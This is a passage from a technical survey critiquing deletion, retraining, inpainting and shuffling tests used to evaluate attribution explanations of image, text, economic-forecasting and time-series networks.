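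Feng and colleagues favour the other reading, that the fragments are off-distribution and the network is overconfident about them. Its training had not taught it to be unsure about a one-word question. They tested a remedy by training the networks further to stay accurate on ordinary examples but be as uncertain as possible on the reduced ones. SQuAD accuracy went from 77.4% to 78.0%, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and human accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%.

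So a network's behaviour on fragments can change a lot while its accuracy on real questions stays about the same. This supports the off-distribution reading, because the response to "did" is weak evidence of how the network handles a complete question. But the remedy had a smaller effect on SNLI, where the average remainder grew only from 1.5 words to 2.2, so shortcuts in the data may explain more of the result there.

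The Tesla example also has a simpler explanation. The network still had the whole paragraph, and it may select "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question gives it no useful information. Replacing "did" with an unrelated word would help test this. If the answer stayed the same, it would be wrong to say that the network relied on "did".

The early steps of a reduction are easier to interpret because the text is still close to a real question. In one SQuAD example, the paragraph gives the places where two football teams practised, and the question is where the Broncos did. "Broncos" was the least important word according to the gradient. Without it, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but the network still gave the right answer with almost the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the network, not in the explanation.

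They may be right, but the low score doesn't prove that the network ignores team names. It might select the Broncos' practice site by default and switch when the question names the Panthers. A tester could check this by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", which makes a realistic question with a different correct answer.

Removing a word can also change the scores of the words that remain. In another SQuAD question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the lowest-ranked word was removed. A deletion test that ranks all the words only once, at the start, would miss this change.

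### Deleting pixels and training again

The off-distribution problem can be measured on images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that correctly classified 76.7% of ImageNet test images. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

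They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a chosen percentage of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination. For comparison, they removed pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, where lower accuracy means a better score for the attribution method.

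| Pixels removed | Birdsnap (%) | Food 101 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edges (Sobel filter) | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Highest gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Highest Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Highest Guided Backprop | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Highest VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

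The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) all did worse than random selection here. Results were similar at most other percentages, but Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three datasets at 10%. The two successful methods compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, then average the squared gradients (SmoothGrad-Squared) or take their variance (VarGrad). Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random.

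Part of the failure may come from how the test ranked pixels. The output responds strongly to a pixel with a large negative gradient, but a ranking from highest to lowest puts that pixel last. At 90% deletion, the remaining pixels would therefore include those with the most negative gradients. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than random. The finding that popular methods cannot beat a random guess thus holds for signed scores, though squaring alone helped much less than SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad did.

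### A different network

ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by measuring the accuracy of other networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network.

The bank's loan networks are a counterexample. Suppose the bank uses the income-only network, and an explanation correctly attributes its decisions entirely to income. If the tester deletes income and retrains, the new network can use tax instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct explanation scores badly. Deleting both lowers accuracy, even though the original network never used tax.

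Hooker and colleagues address the redundancy problem by deleting several percentages of the features and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. This can show that income and tax are redundant, but not which of them the bank's network uses. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly treats ROAR more as an indicator of a dataset's key features than as a measurement of one model.

The experiment that Hooker and colleagues designed to validate ROAR has the same difficulty. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only the first four depend on a hidden signal $z$, and the label is whether $z$ is positive:

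$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, the entries of $a$ after the fourth are zero, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. They fitted a linear model and deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that don't depend on $z$. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it held until they had deleted 75% of the inputs and started on the informative ones. They concluded that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

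However, the same noise value $\eta$, scaled by $d$, appears in all 16 inputs. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four, and the least-squares solution generally does so. Deleting the 12 inputs stops the noise from cancelling. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on them, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model could do without them.

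### Holes that reveal the answer

Another side effect of retraining is that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this as a flaw in ROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed it in detail in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester deletes the object and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can then classify every image by the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good explanation scores poorly on ROAR.

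They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask showing which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. If $I$ denotes mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last term corrects for the mask's contribution, but it is zero if the altered image shows exactly where the holes are, as when the tester fills them with a colour used only for holes.

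Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with linear estimates from the remaining pixels and add some noise, so that the mask is hard to recover. They call the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". They found that with this filling they could skip the retraining without changing the results much, which reduced the computation by up to 99%. The rankings of attribution methods also depended less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first.

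The argument for ROAD is mainly about leaked information and computing time, but skipping the retraining also addresses the objection that a retrained network is a different network, because ROAD measures the one that the attribution scores describe. ROAD does require the original network to treat filled images much as it treats real ones. More consistent rankings don't show that it does, since two tests can agree because they share a bias.

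Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias of this kind by blurring attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. They compared average accuracies for nine kinds of map on three image datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR grade in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD grade in 78, though many of the differences were small.

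The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so that information survives when a tester deletes scattered pixels but not when they delete a solid block. Song and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels in bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset in two ways, neither of which used any information about the network. After retraining, accuracy was 62% when they deleted pixels at random and 5% when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area.

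This also casts doubt on the results of the methods that scored best in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The high scores of these two methods may come partly from the shape of the deleted area. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought their ROAR results level with those of two methods that produce smooth maps.

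### Training the network to accept missing inputs

Hooker and colleagues point out that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way, so they trained new networks for every explanation. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) and Madsen and colleagues (2024) instead train the network to handle masked inputs before they test it.

If the training masks are random, their positions carry no information about the label, so training does not encourage the network to learn the shortcut that affected ROAR. Training with random masks also takes far fewer runs. For one dataset, ROAR needs 450 training runs to test 18 methods at five percentages with five networks each, while a single network that accepts masks can be used for all the tests.

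But training with masks can change what the network relies on. If the bank trains a network on records in which income or tax is sometimes missing, the network has to learn to use either one. Explanations may then be faithful to this network but not to the income-only network the bank would otherwise have used. The method therefore suits developers willing to deploy the mask-trained network, and is less useful to an auditor examining someone else's network.

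Training on random masks may also fail to prepare a network for the deletions that an explanation method selects. Feng and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain about randomly shortened text, but input reduction still cut examples down to very short fragments. The fragments were longer only when they trained the networks on fragments that input reduction had produced. They aimed to raise uncertainty rather than keep predictions accurate, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of mask training, but it is a reason to test networks on selected deletions as well as random ones.

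### Replacing pixels with a realistic picture

Image generators offer a way to test a network that was not trained on masked images. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used Stable Diffusion to fill in deleted areas (inpainting). They first showed that ordinary edits to random pixels (deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour) often changed classifiers' predictions, even though a person could still easily recognise the object. In other examples, the new prediction was a label such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

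The test selects the 10% to 50% of image patches with the highest attribution scores and uses the generator to try to fill them with the classifier's second-ranked class. If the classifier ranked "cat" first and "dog" second, the fill is meant to look like a dog. The result counts as a success for the attribution method only if the prediction changes to "dog", not to another class such as "fountain".

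Cohen and colleagues compared this with the usual perturbations on four classifiers. For each perturbation, they rescaled the attribution methods' grades to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the distance between the real methods' average grade and the grade of a random map.

| Perturbation | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
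| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Common perturbations often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones, especially on AlexNet, which was used here to classify only cats and dogs. Inpainting separated them best on three of the four networks. On ViT-B, the newest of the four, blurring did slightly better and average colour did almost as well, so the failures depend on the network as well as the perturbation.

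A large distance is a good sign only if the attribution methods are better than random. ROAR's results raised the possibility that some are not, in which case a test that fails to separate those methods from random is correct. The distance also doesn't show which map scored better, so it would be just as large if the random map did.

The choice of test also affects which method ranks first. On the three older networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under the ordinary perturbations, but GradCAM or FullGrad did under inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps produce more off-distribution images, and that predictions change for this reason rather than because important pixels were removed. But inpainting may also be biased, since a generator can paint a convincing dog more easily in one large area than in many small ones. Cohen and colleagues used patches because they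 found that the generator struggled with isolated pixels.

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), Qiu, Yang and colleagues raise two further objections to inpainting. An image that looks realistic to people may still be off-distribution for the network, and the generator adds new features when the tester meant only to remove some. They prefer to keep the ordinary perturbations and multiply each output by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how closely the altered image resembles the training data. This gives less weight to unusual images, but the result depends on how well a second model recognises them.

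The objection about added features matters less for finding what would change the network's prediction from "cat" to "dog" than for measuring how much the cat's ears contributed to the original prediction, because that measurement depends on what the generator painted over the ears. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

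Cohen and colleagues also ran a user study on images where their inpainting test and an ordinary test gave higher scores to different attribution maps. The 22 participants gave 656 responses and strongly preferred the maps that scored higher on the inpainting test. The researchers count this as evidence of both plausibility and faithfulness, but participants judged only how well each map fitted the image and the predicted label, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness.

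## Input pruning in economic forecasting networks

Researchers use deletion tests to grade explanations of a network. In the early 1990s, economic forecasters made similar measurements to find inputs they could drop. They often had dozens of possible inputs and only a few hundred past cases, and a network with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in such a small sample. Removing an input also removes its weights, so pruning can make forecasts more accurate.

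### Sensitivity-based pruning

Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, tried to predict the ratings that Standard & Poor's gives to corporate bonds. They had ten financial ratios for each of 196 firms. Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, gives a fuller account of their method, sensitivity-based pruning, which is an early version of the loop that Mirkes later set out:

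1. In a network trained on all the candidate inputs, replace one input by its average in every training example, leave the weights alone, and record how much the squared error rises. Do this for each input.
2. Remove the inputs one at a time, starting with the smallest rise, and retrain after each removal.
3. Estimate each network's error on new data, and choose a network for which the estimate is low.

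The score in step 1 is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\,SE_j(\bar x_i) - SE_j(x_{ij})\,\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $SE_j(x_{ij})$ is the squared error on example $j$ with the real value of input $i$, and $SE_j(\bar x_i)$ is the error with the average in its place. Moody warns against using zero unless the inputs have an average of zero, because the thresholds inside the network have adjusted to each input's usual level.

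The error on the training data can't show when to stop, since it tends to rise with every removal. One alternative is a formula called the final prediction error, which penalizes networks for having many weights. If $Q$ is the number of weights and $E$ the average squared error on the training data, then

$$FPE = E \cdot \frac{1 + Q/N}{1 - Q/N}$$

The other is a form of cross-validation. The forecaster divides the training data into parts, leaves out each part in turn, retrains on the rest and measures the error on the part left out. Each retraining starts from the weights of the network under test, because a random start could lead to a quite different network.

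For the bond ratings, the estimated error was lowest after Moody and Utans removed two of the ten ratios. They also used a separate method to remove individual connections. Together, the two steps reduced the number of weights from 37 to 27. The training error rose from 1.320 to 1.356 rating steps, while the cross-validation error fell from 1.807 to 1.697. They had used cross-validation to choose what to prune, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

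### Forecasting industrial production

In *Input Variable Selection for Neural Networks*, Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) applied the method to the US Index of Industrial Production, a monthly measure of factory and other industrial output. The network predicted the index's change over the next 12 months. The data covered the 480 months from January 1950 to December 1989.

They started with about ten economic series, including the index itself, the Index of Leading Indicators and the S&P 500. The unaltered series and various filtered versions of them made up 48 candidate inputs. The network had three hidden units and one output. They trained it on 360 randomly chosen months and kept the other 120 for testing.

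The cross-validation curve had a local minimum at 13 inputs and the final prediction error had one at 15. Utans and colleagues chose 13, which also gave the lowest error on the test months. That choice removed 35 inputs and reduced the number of weights from 151 to 46.

Each hidden unit has one weight for every input, a threshold, and a weight connecting it to the output, which has its own threshold. Counting thresholds as weights, a network with $I$ inputs and three hidden units therefore has $3(I + 2) + 1$ weights. This gives 151 weights for 48 inputs and 46 for 13 inputs.

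With 360 training months, the final prediction error is 2.44 times the training error for the full network and 1.29 times for the pruned one. The two networks would therefore have the same final prediction error if the pruned network's training error were 89% higher than the full network's.

The paper's stated aim was to lower forecast error, and it reports how many inputs remained after pruning but not which ones. For this purpose, pruning has a clear advantage over an exhaustive search, because 48 inputs can form about 281 trillion subsets, while pruning them one at a time requires fewer than 50 networks, plus retraining for cross-validation.

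### What survival says about an input

The full network may have used some of the 35 removed inputs, and the final network may still receive the same information from another version of the same series. The pruning therefore doesn't show that the 13 remaining inputs are the ones that drive the forecast.

Suppose two inputs are versions of the same series and are always equal. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target equals them too. The three networks below all forecast the target perfectly.

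| Network's forecast | Rise in error when $x_1$ is replaced | Rise in error when $x_2$ is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 4 | 1 |

The scores are correct for each network. In the second, the scores tie, so pruning could keep either input. In the third, $x_2$ has a substantial score, but a forecaster could still remove it and retrain with no loss of accuracy. If training had produced $2x_2 - x_1$ instead, pruning would have kept $x_2$. The 48 inputs came from about ten series, so near-duplicates like these were probably common.

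Moody acknowledges that the method "neglects possible correlations between inputs", and suggests first converting the inputs into uncorrelated combinations. This would make the ranking more reliable but harder to interpret, because each item would combine several economic series. He also expects many networks to perform about equally well, and thinks that with small, noisy data sets nobody could distinguish the best from the nearly best. There are about 193 billion ways to choose 13 inputs from 48, so the study is weak evidence that these 13 were the only good choice.

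Replacing one version of a series with its average also creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. In a recession month, the unaltered index might be set to its 40-year average while a smoothed version stays low. The rise in error then depends partly on how the network extrapolates.

A high score may also not show that an input is useful, because the score is computed from the training data. If the full network used an input to fit chance patterns in its 360 training months, replacing that input would raise the training error even though the input was worthless for forecasting. The score would correctly measure the network's dependence on the input, but the forecaster would still want to remove that input.

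### Random months and overlapping years

The test on 120 unseen months is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its targets overlap. The target for January 1970 is the change from January 1970 to January 1971, and the target for February 1970 is the change from February 1970 to February 1971, so the two share 11 months. If monthly changes were independent and equally variable, the correlation between neighbouring targets would be 11/12, or about 0.92.

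Because Utans and colleagues chose the training months at random, about 94% of the test months had at least one adjacent month in the training set. The network could therefore do well on a test month because economic conditions were similar to those in a month it was trained on. A forecaster in January 1970 has no such help, since the outcome for February is further in the future. Cross-validation has the same problem if the parts are random, as they are in the method's description, so the problem may affect the choice of 13 as well as the final test.

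This doesn't show that pruning made the forecasts worse, because the full network had the same neighbouring months to learn from and still had a higher test error. But overlapping months may favour inputs that help a network recognise a period, so a test on later years might have led to a different list of inputs.

The group had used such a test before. *Economic Forecasting* (Moody, 1995) reports a benchmark in which networks trained on data from 1950 to 1979 forecast the 1980s. For 12-month changes, their error was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is the variance of the target in the training years. A linear regression scored 1.20, and always predicting the training average scored 1.12. This is better evidence that neural networks could forecast industrial production. However, those networks used another pruning method, which removes combinations of weights, so the result doesn't test the choice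 of 13 inputs.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt that one list would suit all 40 years. In experiments on forecasting the 1980s, networks trained on the most recent ten years did better than those trained on 15 or 20. Moody attributes this to changes in the economy, which make older data misleading. Networks trained on five or seven years also did worse than those trained on ten, because the shorter periods contained too little data to average out the noise.

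### Past values of exchange rates and passenger numbers

Forecasters who predict a series from its own past must choose which past values, or lags, to include. Neighbouring lags are often nearly equal, so redundant inputs are hard to avoid.

In *Neural Network Pruning Applied to Real Exchange Rate Analysis*, Kaashoek and van Dijk (2002) removed inputs and hidden units from networks that predict exchange rates. They measured fit by $R^2$, the squared correlation between the network's output and the real series, and scored each input or hidden unit by the fall in $R^2$ when they removed its contribution without retraining. They first tried this on 500 values generated by a known network with two lags and two hidden units. They started with a network of four lags and six hidden units, and pruning reduced it to the original size. This was an easy test because the generated series contained no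 noise.

They then took the yen–dollar rate, adjusted for prices, for every month from January 1957 to March 1998. The first network had five lags and ten hidden units. After they had reduced it to three hidden units, its $R^2$ was 0.9965 and the lags had these scores:

| Lag removed | Fall in $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9012 |
| 2 months | 0.0003 |
| 3 months | 0.9070 |
| 4 months | 0.2584 |
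| 5 months | 0.0197 |

In the original network, the value from three months ago appears to matter as much as last month's. After Kaashoek and van Dijk reduced the network to a single hidden unit and retrained it, only last month's value had a large score. They removed the other four lags, and the final network had an $R^2$ of 0.9962.

Both sets of scores can be right, because they describe different networks. In the larger network, two hidden units produced large outputs of opposite sign that nearly cancelled. Removing one lag probably disrupted this cancellation, as replacing $x_1$ does in the network $2x_1 - x_2$. The five scores add up to about 2.09, more than twice the $R^2$ they are supposed to account for, so they cannot be read as shares of it.

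The squared correlation can also hide dependence, because it ignores the size and sign of the output. If we replace $x_1$ by its average in $2x_1 - x_2$, the forecast becomes $-x_2$, which always has the wrong sign. Its squared correlation with the target is still 1, so $x_1$ would get a score of zero. Kaashoek and van Dijk also plotted the output after each removal, which would reveal such an error.

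Kaashoek and van Dijk's earlier paper, *A simple strategy to prune neural networks*, used the yen–dollar rate from December 1972 to June 1988. Removing any one of the five lags lowered $R^2$ by at least 0.41 in the network with seven hidden units, but with three hidden units, only removing the one-month lag lowered it by more than 0.14. In the final network, removing the two-month lag lowered $R^2$ by 0.0036, but Kaashoek and van Dijk kept that lag because a separate analysis had indicated that the series needs at least two past values.

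A good fit does little to help choose between such networks. In the 2002 study, a linear model with one lag also had an $R^2$ of 0.9962, since exchange rates usually change little from one month to the next. The one-lag neural network did better when each forecast became the input for the next, with a typical error of 0.081, compared with 0.099 for the linear model. But this comparison used the data both models were fitted to, and Kaashoek and van Dijk describe their method as a tool for exploring data.

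*Sensitivity Analysis Applied to Artificial Neural Networks for Forecasting Time Series* (2008) compares forecasts of passenger traffic through the Balearic Islands from a network whose lags were chosen by sensitivity analysis, a network built in the usual way, and ARIMA, a standard family of linear forecasting models. The network with the selected lags forecast most accurately. This supports sensitivity analysis as a way of choosing lags, but a discarded lag may have carried much the same information as one that was kept.

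### Comparing measures by the accuracy they lead to

The same limitation applies to a broader comparison. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (2000), Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa studied 16 ways of ranking a network's inputs on seven classification problems, including credit approval and breast cancer. For each ranking, they removed inputs starting with the lowest-ranked and trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set. They then selected the most accurate set, choosing the smaller one in a tie.

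The measure from Utans and colleagues came first in the overall ranking for ordinary training. Another measure that also sets an input to a fixed value came last, so this approach doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. The top measure didn't lead on every problem. On heart disease, its best set of five inputs gave 76% accuracy, while another measure found five that gave 83%.

Olden and colleagues tested importance measures on simulated data with known relationships. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa instead judged them by the accuracy of newly trained networks, as in ROAR, so a measure could do well by finding a good set of inputs even if it misdescribed the original network. They averaged each input's score over ten networks because the scores depended on the random starting weights. Averaging makes sense when choosing inputs for future networks, but an auditor who wants to know what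 one network uses needs that network's own scores.

In *Improving prediction of neural networks*, Sen, Ghandforoush and Stivason (2004) dropped the inputs that contributed least to networks for predicting mergers and bankruptcies. They concluded that adding variables that seem relevant doesn't necessarily improve predictions.

### Pruning to explain

Other researchers pruned networks to understand them. In *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev wanted networks small enough for a person to write out their rules in words. They removed inputs, hidden units and connections, and simplified the remaining weights. They retrained the network after each change and stopped when it could no longer reach the required accuracy on the training data.

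In one of their examples, a network predicted whether the party holding the US presidency would win the next election. The inputs were yes-or-no answers to 12 questions about the political and economic situation, and the training data were the elections from 1860 to 1980. Pruning left five questions and two neurons.

Gorban and colleagues repeated the process with different network structures, pruning strategies and starting weights. Four questions remained every time: whether the president's party had a serious primary contest, whether there was significant social tension, whether annual economic growth had averaged more than 2.1%, and whether the president had made substantial political changes. The fifth question varied from run to run.

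The repetitions suggest that the four constant questions were hard to replace and that the fifth had substitutes, which a single pruned list could not have shown. But this is a finding about the data and the pruning procedure, since the original 12-question networks may have used all their inputs. Fitting all 31 elections is also not strong evidence for a rule, because five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. Gorban and colleagues report that the questions also gave the right prediction for every election after 1980, but there had been only a few when they wrote.

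They found that networks with the same initial design often led to different rules, and they did not consider this a defect. A user could compare the sets of rules and combine them into a new one. That is reasonable for someone looking for a good theory of elections. But a bank that had to explain why its network declined an applicant could not choose the most appealing rules from several networks, because only one network made the decision.

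## Altered-input tests of modern time-series and weather forecasters

The exchange-rate networks that Kaashoek and van Dijk pruned started with five past values as inputs. Many current forecasting networks take in a hundred or more, and a weather model takes in the state of the whole atmosphere. Testers therefore often disturb a long stretch of history or a whole region of the map at once. They then have to decide how a good forecaster should respond. Testers can use physics to work this out for weather, but there is no agreed answer for economic series.

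### Neighbouring values and impossible histories

Suppose a network forecasts the next hour's temperature by averaging the last ten hourly readings, which have risen steadily from 18.0 to 19.8 °C. A tester replaces the fifth reading, 18.8, with the average of its neighbours, 18.6 and 19.0. The forecast stays the same, because that average is also 18.8. The eight readings with neighbours on both sides all score zero this way, although the network weights all ten equally. If the tester replaces the fifth reading with zero instead, the forecast drops by 1.88 degrees. But a drop from 18.6 to 0 and a jump back to 19.0 would probably mean a broken thermometer, and a more complex network might react to the sudden change as well as to the missing reading.

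Shuffling keeps every value and changes only the order, but it creates histories that would almost never occur. Exchange rates, for example, behave roughly like a series that moves up or down by a random step each day. Shuffling a 96-day window of such a series makes the average squared change from one day to the next about 32 times as large.

Researchers can also generate synthetic series, plant a signal at known time steps, and check whether an attribution method finds those steps. The background noise is hard to choose. If the noise at each step is independent, a network that detects the signal must be using some of the planted steps, but the series lacks the redundancy that makes real ones hard to explain. If neighbouring steps resemble each other, the network may use a step next to a planted one, and a faithful explanation would score poorly, as with Zhang and colleagues' designed images.

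### Shuffling the history

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, compare every element of a sequence with every other element. This comparison, called attention, ignores their order, so designers add a code for each position. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that forecasting transformers still lose much of the order information. They compared three such transformers with a linear model that forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values.

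They either shuffled the history completely or swapped its first and second halves. One dataset contains the daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016. The other, ETTh1, contains hourly oil and load readings from power-grid transformers. The table gives the average rise in squared error over forecasts of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

| Forecaster | Exchange rates, shuffled | Exchange rates, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
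|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 27.3% | 46.8% | 81.1% | 4.8% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | 0.2% | 73.3% | 3.4% |
| Autoformer | 0.1% | 1.1% | 56.9% | 0.5% |
| Informer | 2.0% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |

(The paper prints Informer's averages under the wrong datasets. The table follows the individual errors that the paper lists.)

Zeng and colleagues conclude that transformers preserve little of the order of their input and tend to overfit noisy financial data. On the exchange-rate data, the accuracy of these three forecasters hardly depended on input order, but this does not show that they made no use of the input history.

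The random-step series shows why. In this example, the forecaster sees the past 96 days and predicts the value 96 days ahead, and we measure squared error in units of one day's variance.

| Forecast | Error with the real history | Error with a shuffled history |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 96 | 143.5 |
| Average all 96 past values | 127.5 | 127.5 |

The second forecaster depends on every past value, but shuffling those values can't change its output. It is also less accurate than the first on the real history. The transformers had a similar weakness on the exchange rates. For forecasts 96 days ahead, repeating the latest value gave an error of 0.081, while FEDformer's error was 0.161 and Autoformer's was 0.152. The transformers apparently failed to learn how informative the latest value is, so their lack of sensitivity to order is better evidence about their training than about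 the data.

The rise in error also depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. In the example, shuffling raises the first forecaster's error by 49% at 96 days but by only 7% at 720 days, because most of the error in a distant forecast is unavoidable. The linear model's error likewise rises by 66% at 96 days and 2% at 720 days. A small rise at a long horizon is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster does not use the order of its inputs.

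Shuffling the inputs can change a network's forecasts without changing its error. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 8 and 12 have the same squared error. So a tester who wants to know whether the network responds to input order should compare its forecasts before and after shuffling, as well as its errors.

### What a swap leaves in place

Swapping the halves of the input hurt the linear model more than shuffling did on the exchange rates, but far less than shuffling did on ETTh1. This is probably because the swap removes different information from the two datasets. Exchange rates have no strong daily or weekly cycle, and the latest value is the best predictor. The swap puts a value from the middle of the window in its place.

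Electricity readings follow a daily cycle. By default, Zeng and colleagues gave the transformers 96 hourly values and the linear model 336, so half a window is two days for the transformers and a week for the linear model. If the shuffling experiment used these windows, swapping the halves moved every reading to a position for the same hour of the day and preserved the daily cycle. The small rises in error on ETTh1 would then show only that the forecasters don't need the days in the right order. The full shuffle shows that all but Informer do need some order in the readings.

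Zeng and colleagues also forecast the same 720 hours from either the most recent 96 hours or the 96 hours before those. The older window is a real history, unlike a shuffled one. On electricity use, FEDformer's error rose from 0.251 to 0.265 and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. On road traffic, FEDformer's rose from 0.631 to 0.645 and Autoformer's hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models capture only trends and cycles. However, 96 hours is exactly four days, so the older window has the same daily cycle in the same position, which makes the two windows largely redundant.

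Informer's sensitivity to order isn't low on every dataset either. When Zeng and colleagues left out its position codes on the traffic data, its error at 96 steps rose from 0.719 to 1.035. FEDformer's error fell slightly, from 0.597 to 0.587. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to FEDformer's use of a sequence of timestamps as input, which lets it do without the codes.

### Other transformers and other training

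In response to Zeng and colleagues, *tsGT* (2024) presents a transformer that is very sensitive to order. Shuffling the trained model's input multiplied its typical error by 3.5 to 12. So transformers can use order, and the insensitivity that Zeng and colleagues found is specific to particular models and datasets.

A large rise in error is also hard to interpret. tsGT may use the order of past values to forecast, or it may forecast poorly from any history as jagged as a shuffled one. Permutation importance had the same problem when the shuffled rows were unlike the training data. Perturbations that keep the history plausible, such as shifting the window by a few days, would help distinguish the two explanations.

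Training affects which histories are unfamiliar to a network. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) proposes training transformers on time steps drawn at random from the past, rather than on consecutive ones, and reports that they can still make reasonable predictions. Deleting some of the history is a fairer test of such a network than of one trained only on consecutive steps, as it is for classifiers trained on masked inputs, but the result applies only to that network.

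Input tests also can't show which part of a forecasting system makes it sensitive to changes in the input. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) compares forecasters built on language models, including Time-LLM, with modified versions that lack the language model. Shuffling and masking the input damaged the forecasts of the original and modified versions by similar amounts. The modified versions also ran faster and, in most cases, forecast better. Anyone who had tested only the original systems might have credited the language model with understanding the order of the series.

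### Shocks to an inflation forecaster

A tester can also change one economic series by a large amount instead of reordering the past. *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks* (Paranhos, 2020) did this with networks that forecast US inflation up to two years ahead. The data were 128 monthly series from 1959 to 2019. Most of the networks included a long short-term memory (LSTM) component, which reads the data one month at a time and carries a summary forward.

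Paranhos shocked one series at a time by three standard deviations, re-estimated the network, and measured the mean squared difference between the new forecasts and the original ones. Paranhos then averaged these scores within eight groups of series so that the groups could be compared. Consumption ranked first or second most often, followed by output and income, and then prices. The labour market and the group of interest and exchange rates seemed to matter little.

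Paranhos re-estimated the network for every shock, so the scores don't describe one fixed network. They may also include differences unrelated to the shock, because two networks trained on identical data could differ noticeably. The paper reports that forecasts depend strongly on a network's random starting weights, and it averages 1,400 networks to get its main forecasts.

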